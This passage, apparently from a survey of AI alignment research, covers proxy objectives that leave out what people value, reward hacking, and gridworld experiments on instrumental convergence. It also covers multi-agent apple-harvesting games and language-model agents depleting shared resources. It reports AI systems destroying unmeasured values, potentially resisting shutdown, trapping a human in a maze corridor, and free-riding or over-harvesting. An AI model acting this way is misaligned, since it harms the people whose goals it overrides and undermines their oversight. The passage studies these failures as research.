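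The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility people gain from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. The condition is guaranteed to hold if sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero; *U* and *C* are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute; and an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed minimum of resources.

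The loss in the two-goods example is limited because the square roots do not allow negative amounts. The loss can grow without limit if *b* can go into deficit, as a water supply can, and people's utility is −e^(−*a*) − e^(−*b*). The constraint is still *a* + *b* ≤ 10. At (2, 2) people's utility is −0.27. If the floor of *b* is −3, the AI ends at (13, −3) and their utility is about −20. With a floor of −5 it is about −148, and with a floor of −10 about −22,000.

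Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content. People's utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. To represent limited attention and screen space, the model caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each attribute. An AI that gives equal weight to revenue and engagement, and none to the rest, ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, so utility is about 14.1. In their simulation, utility rises at first and later falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the AI's objective includes.

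### When do people end up worse off than before?

Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because a floor may stop the AI before people fall below their starting point, as it does from (2, 2). It is too strong because it rules out every utility function that has a worst possible value, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. We could squeeze the exponential utility above into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how people rank the outcomes. The AI would do exactly the same, but the loss would no longer be unlimited. (The change would affect people's attitude to gambles, so it is not a mere change of units.)

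He proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than the start. When the condition holds, the first theorem implies that an AI that reaches a final state leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. In the two-goods example, states without any *b* give people at most 3.16, so the condition holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). Actual Balance assumes much of what it is meant to explain, but checking it means answering a practical question, whether any amount of the things in the objective could make up for losing what it leaves out.

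### Remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse three remedies, assuming smooth functions with diminishing returns.

In the first, the AI keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, an idealised form of the impact penalties that later sections discuss. People's utility can then rise only through the attributes in the proxy, so a suitable proxy matches it exactly. In the two-goods example, the AI would stop at (8, 2). But the AI must hold constant many things that nobody has listed for it. A reviewer of the paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) noted the same flaw as in the sushi simulation, that if a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the AI has to keep cutting it back.

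The second remedy lets people replace the proxy or switch the AI off at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the AI can be wasteful, because it might destroy a great deal of *b* for a tiny gain in *a* before anyone reacts. The paper therefore assumes an efficient AI, which takes from omitted attributes only as much as it can use. At each interval, people give the AI a new proxy made up of the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. For a small enough step, raising the proxy score then also raises people's utility. At (8, 2) they would switch the objective from *a* to *b*, and then stop the AI at (5, 5). This works only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene, and does not resist their interventions.

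The third method combines the other two. At each step, the proxy covers the most and the least sensitive attributes while the AI holds all the others fixed. This leads to the best feasible state but needs the assumptions of both of the other methods.

The same reviewer objected that people must know their true utility function to work out sensitivities, and that if they knew it, they could simply give it to the AI. This slightly overstates what people need to know. At (8, 2), they need to know only that they would now rather have more *b* than more *a*, not the value of every possible state. But they do have to notice that *b* matters, and Neth adds that some attributes may be impossible to measure.

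His own, more modest suggestion is to run the AI until things start to get worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. This still requires people to be able to tell when things are getting worse, even if the effects are delayed or have other causes.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The helpful first phase occurs only if the AI's objective includes something that people also value. Suppose the objective includes only a third good, which is useless to people but uses the same ten units. Starting from (2, 2), the AI could take the six units of slack without affecting anyone, but it would then take the remaining four, and people's utility would fall from 2.83 to 0. More slack would only delay this outcome.

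The model also assumes that the AI can always trade one attribute for another, but often it can't, because things people value tend to depend on each other. If *b* is workers' health, and producing five units of *a* requires one unit of *b*, the AI stops at about (8.33, 1.67). People's utility is then 4.18, only slightly below the 4.24 they had when the slack ran out. This protection lasts until the AI finds a way to produce *a* without healthy workers.

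An AI also need not be completely indifferent to what its designers failed to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI that divides a fixed budget of effort between measured and unmeasured qualities. A share λ of its motivation comes from the measured score and the rest from what its designers really want. They prove that it puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities, but not necessarily none. If we apply their weights to the two goods with λ = ½, the AI maximises √*a* + ½√*b* and stops at (8, 2). With λ = 0.9, it goes on to about (9.9, 0.1), and people's utility falls to 3.46.

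An objective that includes everything people value can still fail to protect them if it weighs the trade-offs differently than they do. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies of this kind, which increase with every attribute people value. For example, an AI that runs a restaurant may care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that when the set of feasible states is bounded, some such proxy pushes people's utility to a level η or below if and only if there is a state with utility η or lower where no attribute can rise without another falling.

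In the two-goods example, these are the states on the line *a* + *b* = 10. The two ends are the worst of them for people, with a value of 3.16. An AI that maximises *a* + 0.1*b* goes to (10, 0) even though it values both goods. The AI with the objective √*a* + ½√*b* stops before reaching that end because *b* becomes more valuable to it as *b* gets scarcer. The theorem shows only that harmful proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues leave open how likely training is to produce one.

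The remaining assumption is that the AI never stops seeking more *a*. If it wanted only eight units, it would have no reason to go beyond (8, 2). Real systems also optimise imperfectly. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that training errors always leave a gap between a model's behaviour and its specified objective. But they also argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm, so they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

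In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a model without any shared stock. Their AI chooses a plan to maximise a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They prove that the objective must contain a minimum amount of information about people's preferences for a very capable AI to stay above a safety threshold. This minimum is proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the best average chance that such an AI has of bringing about any one particular outcome. If *p* is one in a million, the objective has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

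This proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second version groups similar outcomes and gives each group a single value, but still treats the groups as unrelated. Human preferences have much more structure than that, so far less information could be needed in practice.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weaker AI can do good with a poor objective. Some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, gives the designers a better result than the best plan chosen without knowledge of the world or their preferences. This holds however little information the designers can supply, provided that some of the plans that look equally good in advance turn out better than others. The proof does not establish where to set the limit on optimisation.

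## A human and an AI with unrelated goals in a gridworld

An AI with an incomplete objective still values some of the things that people value. In *Instrumental convergence*, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) instead studied an AI whose goal is unrelated to people's goals. Their experiments take place in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of square cells. Two programs move around each gridworld, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. Harris and Suo measured how much POWER each program has for every combination of their positions.

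### The human learns first

Stavrianos's multiplayer definition of POWER covers single-round games. Harris and Suo needed a definition for agents that act over many steps, and they based it on the following procedure.

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, *R*ₕ for the human and *R*ₐ for the AI.
2. Find the policy πₕ that earns the human the most under *R*ₕ while the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze πₕ, and find the policy πₐ that earns the AI the most under *R*ₐ against a human who follows πₕ.
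4. For every state, work out what each agent can expect to earn from there if the human follows πₕ and the AI follows πₐ.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and take the average.

The order of the steps reflects the assumption that people learn much faster than nature evolves, and that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people. Nature therefore seems fixed while people learn, and people would seem fixed while the AI learns.

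If Vₕ(*s*) and Vₐ(*s*) are the expected discounted rewards from step 4, the two formulas are

POWERₕ(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over pairs (*R*ₕ, *R*ₐ), of [Vₕ(*s*) − *R*ₕ(*s*)]

POWERₐ(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over pairs (*R*ₕ, *R*ₐ), of [Vₐ(*s*) − *R*ₐ(*s*)]

The formulas look like the one for a single agent, which uses the value of the agent's optimal policy. With two agents, however, the best policy for each depends on what the other does. Extending the single-agent formula directly would mean using the agents' values at a Nash equilibrium, and a game can have several equilibria with different values, as the coordination game with two coins does. The procedure avoids having to choose among equilibria because the human optimises against an AI that moves randomly and the AI optimises against a frozen human, so the other agent's behaviour is already fixed in each case.

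This solution changes the meaning of the human's POWER. The AI's policy is optimal in the world where the experiment measures POWER, but the human's policy is not, because it was optimized for an AI that moves at random. Vₕ is therefore not the human's attainable utility. Under Stavrianos's definition, a player's own mistakes do not reduce its POWER, but here the human's mistakes do. A low value can mean that the human has few opportunities or that its policy is outdated.

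### Nine cells

The first shared world is a three-by-three grid. At each step, each agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put. The agents can pass through each other and share a cell, so there are 81 joint positions. Each reward function assigns every joint position a random number between 0 and 1. An agent has the most moves available in the centre, which is close to every other cell, and the fewest in a corner.

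If the two agents always have the same reward function, they receive the same reward at every step. Their POWER is then the same in every state, so its correlation across the 81 states is exactly 1. The human has the most POWER when both agents are in the centre. If one is in the centre and the other is in a corner, the human has slightly more POWER when the AI is in the centre (0.9206) than when the human is (0.9139). The AI has adapted to the human's policy, so it makes better use of a good position for both agents.

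One reader asked whether two agents with the same goal might still fight over resources if neither was sure what the other was thinking, since each might want to survive to make sure the goal was achieved. The model provides little evidence about this, because the AI knows the human's policy perfectly and the human plans without taking a goal-directed AI into account.

When the reward functions are unrelated, the correlation drops to about −0.5. The human has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. The AI's POWER also rises as it moves towards the centre, but hardly depends on where the human is. Harris and Suo call this pattern instrumental misalignment by default. Unrelated final goals are enough to make states that are more useful to one agent tend to be less useful to the other.

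To find out how much agreement would cancel the effect, the researchers gave the AI the human's exact reward function with probability β and an unrelated one otherwise. The correlation between the agents' rewards is then β, and the correlation between their POWER reaches zero when β is about 0.2.

That threshold applies only to this way of mixing, in which the human faces a one-in-five chance of an AI with exactly the same goal and a four-in-five chance of an AI with an unrelated one. The threshold might be different for an AI that was certain to give the human's goal some weight. The two researchers also warn that a correlation between rewards is a poor measure of alignment outside such experiments. Two reward functions can agree over most states while the AI's highest-reward state is among the worst for the human, and a capable AI will head for that state.

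### How agents that never touch can get in each other's way

The AI's position matters to the human, even though the two agents can pass through each other, because the human's rewards depend on where both agents are. When the AI moves to another cell, the human faces a completely different set of rewards for its own next move.

A one-step game is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose each agent chooses between two cells, so there are four joint positions. Each position has a random reward between 0 and 1 for the human and an unrelated one for the AI. The human planned for an AI that moves at random, so it picks the cell with the higher average reward over the AI's two possible positions. The AI knows which cell the human's policy will pick, and chooses whichever of the two remaining joint positions gives it the higher reward. An agent's POWER is then its expected reward from the step.

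| Human's options | AI's options | Human's POWER | AI's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 1.28 |

The pattern is the same as on the grid. The AI's POWER depends only on its own options. The human gains from having more options, but gains less if the AI also has more. This is because averaging over the AI's possible positions makes the human's two cells more alike, so the choice between them is less valuable. Across the four rows, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is about −0.17.

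The game is still far from zero-sum. If both agents go from one option to two, the human's POWER rises from 0.50 to 0.62 and the AI's from 0.50 to 0.67. A negative correlation means only that when one agent has high POWER in a state, the other tends to have low POWER there, so a move between states can benefit both.

The correlation also does not measure how much the human loses when the AI pursues its goal. With two options each, the human's expected reward is 0.67 if it knows that the AI will stand still, 0.62 if the AI moves at random, and 0.62 if the AI pursues its own goal. The last two figures are equal because an unrelated goal is equally likely to take the AI to either cell, whatever the human prefers. The human therefore loses 0.05 relative to an inactive AI and nothing relative to one that moves at random. Over many steps the last two figures can differ, since an AI that plans ahead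 may change what the human is able to do later. A world without the AI cannot serve as a baseline, because every reward depends on both agents' positions.

Two changes to the game would remove the negative correlation. One is to tell the human the AI's goal. The human could then predict how the AI would respond to each move, so each cell would lead to a single known reward. With two options, the human would expect a reward of 0.67, however many options the AI had.

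The other change is to make each agent's reward depend only on its own cell. As long as the agents can pass through each other, neither would then affect the other, and the correlation would be zero on the nine-cell grid too. The −0.5 therefore comes entirely from rewarding joint positions. Such rewards are sometimes realistic, since a person who wants a quiet garden cares where the neighbour's machines are. But the human in these experiments cares as much about the AI's position as about its own, which is much more than most neighbours care about each other's positions.

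### A maze with a dead end

The second shared world is a maze of 31 cells, with junctions, corridors and dead ends. Harris and Suo kept the agents' goals unrelated throughout, and varied how far ahead the agents plan and whether they can stand in the same cell. Short-sighted agents have a discount factor of 0.1, so a reward two steps away counts for a tenth as much as a reward one step away. Far-sighted agents have a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward loses half its value after about 69 steps. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

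| | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

In *Summary of the sequence*, an earlier post in the same series, Harris found that a single far-sighted agent's POWER is concentrated in a few central cells, while a short-sighted agent's is spread over many local junctions. He took this as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete for the few best places. But two agents that value the same cell need not conflict over it if both can occupy it. When the agents in the maze can share cells, the correlation is weaker for the far-sighted pair than for the short-sighted one.

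For short-sighted agents, banning the human and the AI from sharing a cell reduced the conflict between their goals, even though the ban makes every cell a rival resource. When the agents can share cells, the human's POWER is 0.680 if the AI stands right next to the human in a corridor, and 0.653 if the AI stands at a junction further away, where it has more moves. Under the ban, the neighbouring AI blocks one of the human's moves, which lowers the human's POWER to 0.640. With the AI at the junction, the human's POWER is almost unchanged at 0.651, so the human is now better off when the AI is further away.

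The AI also has less POWER when the human is next to it, because the human blocks the AI's moves too. Both agents therefore have more POWER when they are not adjacent, which brings the correlation closer to zero.

Far-sighted agents lose little from a blocked move if they can take another route or wait a few steps. But a corridor in the upper right of the maze has only one exit, and a human inside cannot leave while the AI stands there. The human's POWER is much lower in the two cells where the AI can trap it. The AI's POWER is highest in these same states, which lower the correlation from −0.32 to −0.45.

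The ban briefly hinders both agents but gives one of them a lasting advantage, and which effect dominates depends on how far ahead the agents look. When the researchers tried different discount factors, they were surprised that signs of corridor blocking appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9. Below that level, being able to trap the human does not visibly increase the AI's POWER.

To block the corridor, the AI has to stay at its mouth and give up most of its own freedom of movement. A reader of the series had asked about a car buyer who gains an advantage by publicly committing to a maximum price. Harris replied that corridor blocking is another case of giving up one's own options to limit someone else's, but pointed out that the AI has more POWER when it keeps its options open than when it is blocking the way. The AI gains from having the *option* to trap the human. For some of the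 many goals it might have, using that option will be worth the lost freedom of movement.

The AI benefits from trapping the human partly because the rewards are joint. Its reward depends on the human's position as well as its own, so it benefits directly from controlling where the human stands. If its reward depended only on its own cell, the AI would gain nothing from keeping the human in the corridor, except perhaps a clear path.

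The trap is still closer to the usual worry about AI than the correlations are, because the AI physically restricts the human and benefits from doing so, even though their goals are unrelated. Removing the dead end or adding a second exit would eliminate this particular trap without changing the AI's goals.

### From the maze to real AI systems

Harris describes the results as "direct experimental evidence" for the instrumental convergence thesis. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a paper on alignment, disputes this reading, arguing that this study and similar ones may set up conditions in which instrumental convergence takes the form of zero-sum competition, and that nobody has shown such competition to be inevitable. The setting does matter a great deal, but "zero-sum" is the wrong term for these games. Their most important built-in condition is that each agent's reward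 depends on where the other stands.

Another such condition is that the human never adapts. A human who had once been stuck in the corridor would learn to avoid it when the AI was near, and would then lose only the use of the corridor, not the freedom to move around the rest of the maze. The researchers regard their setting as a useful model of the limiting case in which AI learns far faster than people do, but not of the period before that. They also say that their definition of POWER is of little use for contests between roughly equal opponents, such as two chess players.

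In all the reported experiments, the AI moves at random while the human trains. Early tests suggested that if the AI follows a fixed rule instead, the human's policy tends to be easier for the AI to exploit later. Some of the human's loss of POWER may therefore come from poor preparation during training.

Randomly drawn rewards may not be a good guide to the goals of real systems. Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, argues that instrumental convergence always depends on assumptions about which goals AIs will have and how they turn goals into plans. The environment determines which plans are possible and how difficult each would be, but which one the AI carries out depends on how it chooses. In the maze, the walls make the trap possible, and the AI uses it whenever that earns more reward because the experiment assumes that the AI perfectly optimises its randomly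 drawn reward function. An AI that refused to trap anyone would sometimes earn less reward, and whether real systems will accept that depends on how developers train them.

Training also tends to produce goals that are related but not identical to the intended ones. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value collecting keys as well, so where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. In the mixing scheme used on the nine-cell grid, every AI either shares the human's goal completely or has an unrelated one. The threshold of 0.2 is therefore no guide to how closely a trained system's goals would have to match people's.

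*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) looks for signs of instrumental convergence in versions of the language model OLMo-3 saved at different stages of its training. A second model judges OLMo-3's answers to six types of task based on classic examples of convergent behaviour. The paper treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis, and cites the argument that agents with different goals may also pursue different means. Its method avoids random reward functions and grids, but it measures what the model writes, not whether the model's success leaves anyone else with fewer options.

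Even within the gridworlds, a correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect. In a maze where the correlation is −0.54 and the agents can share cells, moving the AI from the corridor to the junction reduces the short-sighted human's POWER by only about 4 per cent. The correlation also weights every joint position equally, including those the agents would rarely reach.

A positive correlation would not rule out rivalry. Two friends who play the building game Minecraft together may benefit from each other's work in most situations, but if one mines a block of gold, the other can't mine it. Harris and Suo therefore treat instrumental misalignment as a sufficient but not necessary sign of instrumental convergence.

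The experiments prove that the effects can occur, but the researchers reported only a handful of the hundreds they ran, and they describe their evidence as anecdotal examples rather than a systematic investigation. They believe that instrumental misalignment by default is fairly robust, but add that it would be good news if they were wrong. For future work, they suggest a more realistic distribution of rewards, since real rewards are often rare and very unequal, while theirs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They are especially interested in finding settings where the misalignment does not occur.

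Gladstone AI, which Harris co-founded and where the two did the research, released the code as POWERplay in October 2022 to make such work easier. It estimates the POWER of agents in worlds that the user designs, and includes commands that reproduce every figure in the series. The company hoped that a capable graduate student could repeat the experiments within an hour and have new results within a week. No published study appears to have used the code since. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies a user, a bystander and an assistant in a gridworld called Disempower-Grid, which runs on different software. POWERplay could make it easier to run an experiment that keeps the ban on sharing cells but lets each agent's reward depend only on its own position. If the AI still gained POWER from being able to trap the human, this would show that the corridor result doesn't require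 the AI's reward to depend on where the human stands.

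## Learning agents that compete for apples

The rewards in Harris and Suo's gridworlds depended only on where the agents stood, so nothing could run out. In 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind built gridworlds around a resource that agents can use up. The agents collect apples, and an apple that one agent eats is gone for the others. Their goals are symmetric rather than unrelated, since each tries to collect as many apples as possible for itself.

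These games are social dilemmas, in which each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all of them end up worse off if everyone acts that way. How much the agents lose depends largely on how the apples grow back.

### Gathering: apples on a timer

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) introduced a two-player game called Gathering. Players earn 1 point for each apple they collect, and a new apple appears in the same place after a fixed number of steps. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. A hit does not change either player's score, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

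Each agent was a small neural network that learned to estimate the future reward from each action. The two agents learned separately over 40 million steps, each treating the other as part of the environment. The researchers varied how long apples took to return and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. They measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce and removals were long, and fired less when apples were plentiful or removals were short.

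A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a player can pick at most one apple every four steps and needs five steps to aim at and hit a rival.

| | Scarce apples, long removal | Scarce apples, short removal | Plentiful apples, long removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New apples per step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Each player's harvest per step when both play | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A lone player's harvest per step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
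| Length of removal, in steps | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Attacker's gain while the rival is out | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Attacker's loss while aiming | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Net effect on the attacker | +1 | 0 | −1.25 |

When apples are scarce, the attacker picks the ones its victim would have had, so it gains nearly as much from a single attack as the victim loses. When apples are plentiful, the victim misses more than six and the attacker gets none of them. Leibo and colleagues found that even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack if apples returned faster than one agent could collect them, because there were enough for both.

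To classify the game, the researchers matched policies from peaceful and aggressive settings against each other and put the average rewards in a two-by-two table. When the result was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier game of farming and arming. An aggressive player could take most of the apples from a peaceful one. Two aggressive players kept removing each other, but each got some time alone with the apples, so fighting back was better than staying peaceful. Both did even better if neither fought, so Gathering is not zero-sum, although every apple is a rival resource.

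Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, since the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Larger networks were also more aggressive. But in Wolfpack, a second game in the same study, larger networks cooperated more. In that game, two wolves earn more if both are close when one catches the prey. The researchers attribute both results to larger networks being better at learning difficult behaviour, since hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. These results therefore give no general reason to expect more capable agents to fight more.

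### A stock that can run out

Apples in Gathering always grow back, so heavy harvesting does no lasting damage to the supply. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game, later known as Harvest, in which the supply can run out for good. An empty spot can grow a new apple only while there are other apples within two cells of it. The chance of regrowth at each step is 1 per cent with one or two apples nearby, 5 per cent with three or four, and 10 per cent with more.

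Suppose a patch has six spots, all close enough to help each other regrow.

| Apples left hanging | Chance per empty spot | Expected new apples per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.10 |

Agents that always leave three apples hanging can harvest about 150 new ones in 1,000 steps. The three they take at the start and the three they take at the end bring the total to about 156, or 13 each for twelve agents. If they take all six apples at the start, they average half an apple each and nothing grows back.

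Suppose one agent breaks the rule and takes one of the last three apples. The third apple takes about 25 steps to grow back, and the others harvest nothing while they wait. The group loses about 3.8 apples so that one agent can have one. With two agents, the rule-breaker bears half of this loss, 1.9 apples, so the extra apple is not worth taking. With twelve, its share is about 0.3, so every agent has an incentive to break the rule.

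### Collapse, recovery and exclusion

A single agent alone in a small orchard learned to harvest sustainably. When Perolat and colleagues trained a group of agents, the group's behavior went through three phases.

For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered clumsily, ate the apples they came across and soon stopped using the beam, which seemed to bring them nothing. Apples stayed plentiful, and the total harvest was close to its peak.

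The agents then became so good at harvesting that they emptied the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, the group as a whole collected less than half as many apples as when the agents had moved at random.

From about episode 1,500 the harvest began to recover. The agents had learned that tagging a rival could save an apple for themselves, first when apples were scarce and later when they were more common. Each tag removed an agent for 25 steps, so fewer agents harvested at once and the apples could regrow. The total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level. In a version without tagging, agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

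Fighting protected the orchard, but the agents fought more than was good for them as a group. Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging, no matter how many others did. The equilibrium was therefore for every agent to tag, although average returns would have been highest if seven had not.

Walls made it easier to keep rivals out. On maps where each region of the orchard had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the harvest for a long time. The others eventually caught up if all the regions were equally productive, but never did if one was richer. The early lead disappeared when the researchers added more entrances or removed the walls, so one agent's advantage depended on the map, as it did in Harris and Suo's maze.

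People also divide shared resources into territories. Perolat and colleagues cite lobster fisheries, and laboratory games in which participants did this without being told to.

### Work that benefits everyone

In Cleanup, another game of this kind, apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river is clean enough. An agent that cleans the river has less time to pick apples, and the apples that grow as a result go to whichever agent reaches them first.

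Ordinary learning agents struggled with both Cleanup and Harvest. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues changed the agents' objective instead of the environment. They gave an agent extra reward for influencing others. They measured influence by comparing another agent's likely next move with what it would have been if the first agent had acted differently. Groups with such agents collected more in both games. In one Cleanup run, the influential agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when there were apples outside their view. Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent could also influence others in uncooperative ways.

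More recently, Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had two language models write a program to control ten agents and let them revise it three times after seeing how it performed. In one condition, the model saw only the average reward. In the other, it also saw measures of efficiency, equality, peace and sustainability (how late in the game agents are still finding apples). The table gives the total reward per step.

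| Game | Model | Reward only | Reward and social measures | Simple learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 | 0.77 |
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 | 0.77 |
| Cleanup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 | −0.16 |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 | −0.16 |

The social measures helped most in Cleanup, where a low reward can result from either too few cleaners or too many. Low sustainability suggests there are too few, and low equality suggests there are too many. In Gathering, programs written with the social measures divided the map into territories and never fired. Some programs written without the measures included elaborate combat routines that wasted moves.

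One program controls all ten agents, so these results do not show that rival agents have learned to get along. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) notes that a shared program turns the dilemma into a joint scheduling problem. In that follow-up, an AI agent redesigned the prompts and tools given to the program-writing model. When it aimed for the highest total in Cleanup, Gemini's programs earned 3.20 per step with an equality score of 0.55, where 1 means equal shares. When it aimed to help the worst-off agent, they earned 3.16 with a score of 0.98, because the agents took turns cleaning. Cleanup therefore allows a productive and fair outcome, but separate agents with their own interests would still have to find it and keep to it.

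### Language models playing for themselves

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can. Eight recent language models played variants of Cleanup and Harvest with partly hidden rules, such as which tools clean which waste. The agents played in teams of five, but each acted separately, could not talk to the others, and was told that only its own score counted. They played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and could carry notes from one trial to the next.

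In the Harvest variant, no team of identical models kept its orchard alive for a full trial. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 earned 13.5 points each on average, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the other six models. Claude's teams preserved their orchards the longest, but part of their lead in points came from picking apples when they were worth the most. Their restraint weakened with experience. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents noted that holding back did not benefit them because others would take the apples anyway.

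In the Cleanup variant, most teams left the cleaning to fewer and fewer agents. This can be a sensible division of labour. Cleaning and returns stayed high in Claude's teams, but total cleaning and returns fell in four other models' teams. In one trial, a GPT-6 Luna agent ate 39 apples without going to the river, while a teammate cleared 49 cells of waste and ate nothing.

Guo and colleagues also put five different models in one team. In Cleanup, Claude kept cleaning even though two of the others had almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In Harvest, the mixed team emptied the orchard as quickly as single-model teams of the less restrained models did. Claude wrote in one of its notes that leaving apples to regrow was "futile" and that it should eat fast.

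One cooperative agent could sustain the apple supply in Cleanup but not in Harvest. A clean river helps apples grow no matter who picks them, but in Harvest any rival can eat an apple that a restrained agent leaves on the tree. Tagging did not solve the problem either, and one Claude agent noted that tagging the worst offender once or twice had not stopped it.

The study used only three versions of each game, so small differences between models mean little. Results from teams of identical models are also hard to interpret. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) points out that an agent that responds to the stakes can produce the same pattern of play among its copies as one that follows a fixed rule. In that study, language models could contribute to a common effort to avoid a shared loss. No model stopped contributing altogether, even when its partners were scripted so that every contribution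 was wasted. Cooperation among language models may therefore be partly a habit, which would make it less fragile in some settings and easier to exploit in others.

Restraint also fails when the environment cannot supply what the agents need, however they behave. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a simulated fishery in which five agents each need seven units of fish per round. The fish left in the lake double every round, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the agents can take 50 units a round indefinitely, which is more than the 35 they need. If capacity falls to 56, the sustainable catch falls to 28, and the agents must find resources elsewhere, reduce their needs or lose members.

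### An AI that allocates a human commons

An AI can also manage a shared resource without competing for it. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of four people who shared a pool of up to 200 units. Each round, a planner gave each person some units, and the person chose how many to return. Returned units grew by 40 per cent. Someone who received 50 could return 36, which grew back to about 50, and keep 14. Keeping all 50 gave them more that round but shrank the pool.

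The researchers trained neural networks to imitate people who had played earlier games. They then trained an AI planner on these simulated players to maximise the total that all four players kept over the whole game. They tested the planner and three fixed rules on new groups of people, with 40 groups for each.

When the planner gave everyone equal shares, people could keep their units and rely on others to refill the pool. Only 5 per cent of these games lasted all 40 rounds. When shares were proportional to what each person had last returned, 60 per cent lasted, but never with all four people still taking part. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they could never rejoin. An equal mix of the two rules kept all four people playing to the end in 30 per cent of games.

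Under the AI planner, 65 per cent of games lasted, and in more than half of those all four people were still active. People kept about 150 per cent more in total than under the proportional rule, the best of the fixed rules, and the gains were more evenly spread. The planner gave more equal shares when the pool was full and favoured people who returned more when it was low. It often excluded people who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Temporary exclusion had also relieved pressure on the stock in Harvest, but the agents there tagged each other for their own benefit.

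Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule that imitates the planner. It mixes equal and proportional shares, with a weight of (pool ÷ 200)²² on equal shares. When the pool is full, everyone gets the same amount. The weight falls to about 32 per cent at 190 units and only about 10 per cent at 180, so people who have returned little get much more than a proportional share only when the pool is nearly full.

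In a second experiment, people kept about as much under this rule as under the AI planner. A retrained planner later did somewhat better than the rule, but with less equal results. People still preferred the rule and considered it fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because the instructions described how the rule worked but gave only the AI's goal.

In a further test, groups played three games in a row. The total amount that people kept rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule. The participants all came from the United Kingdom and the United States, and the game was simpler than managing most real shared resources. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the harder case of a network in which each participant is also a local pool, so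 no single stock serves everyone.

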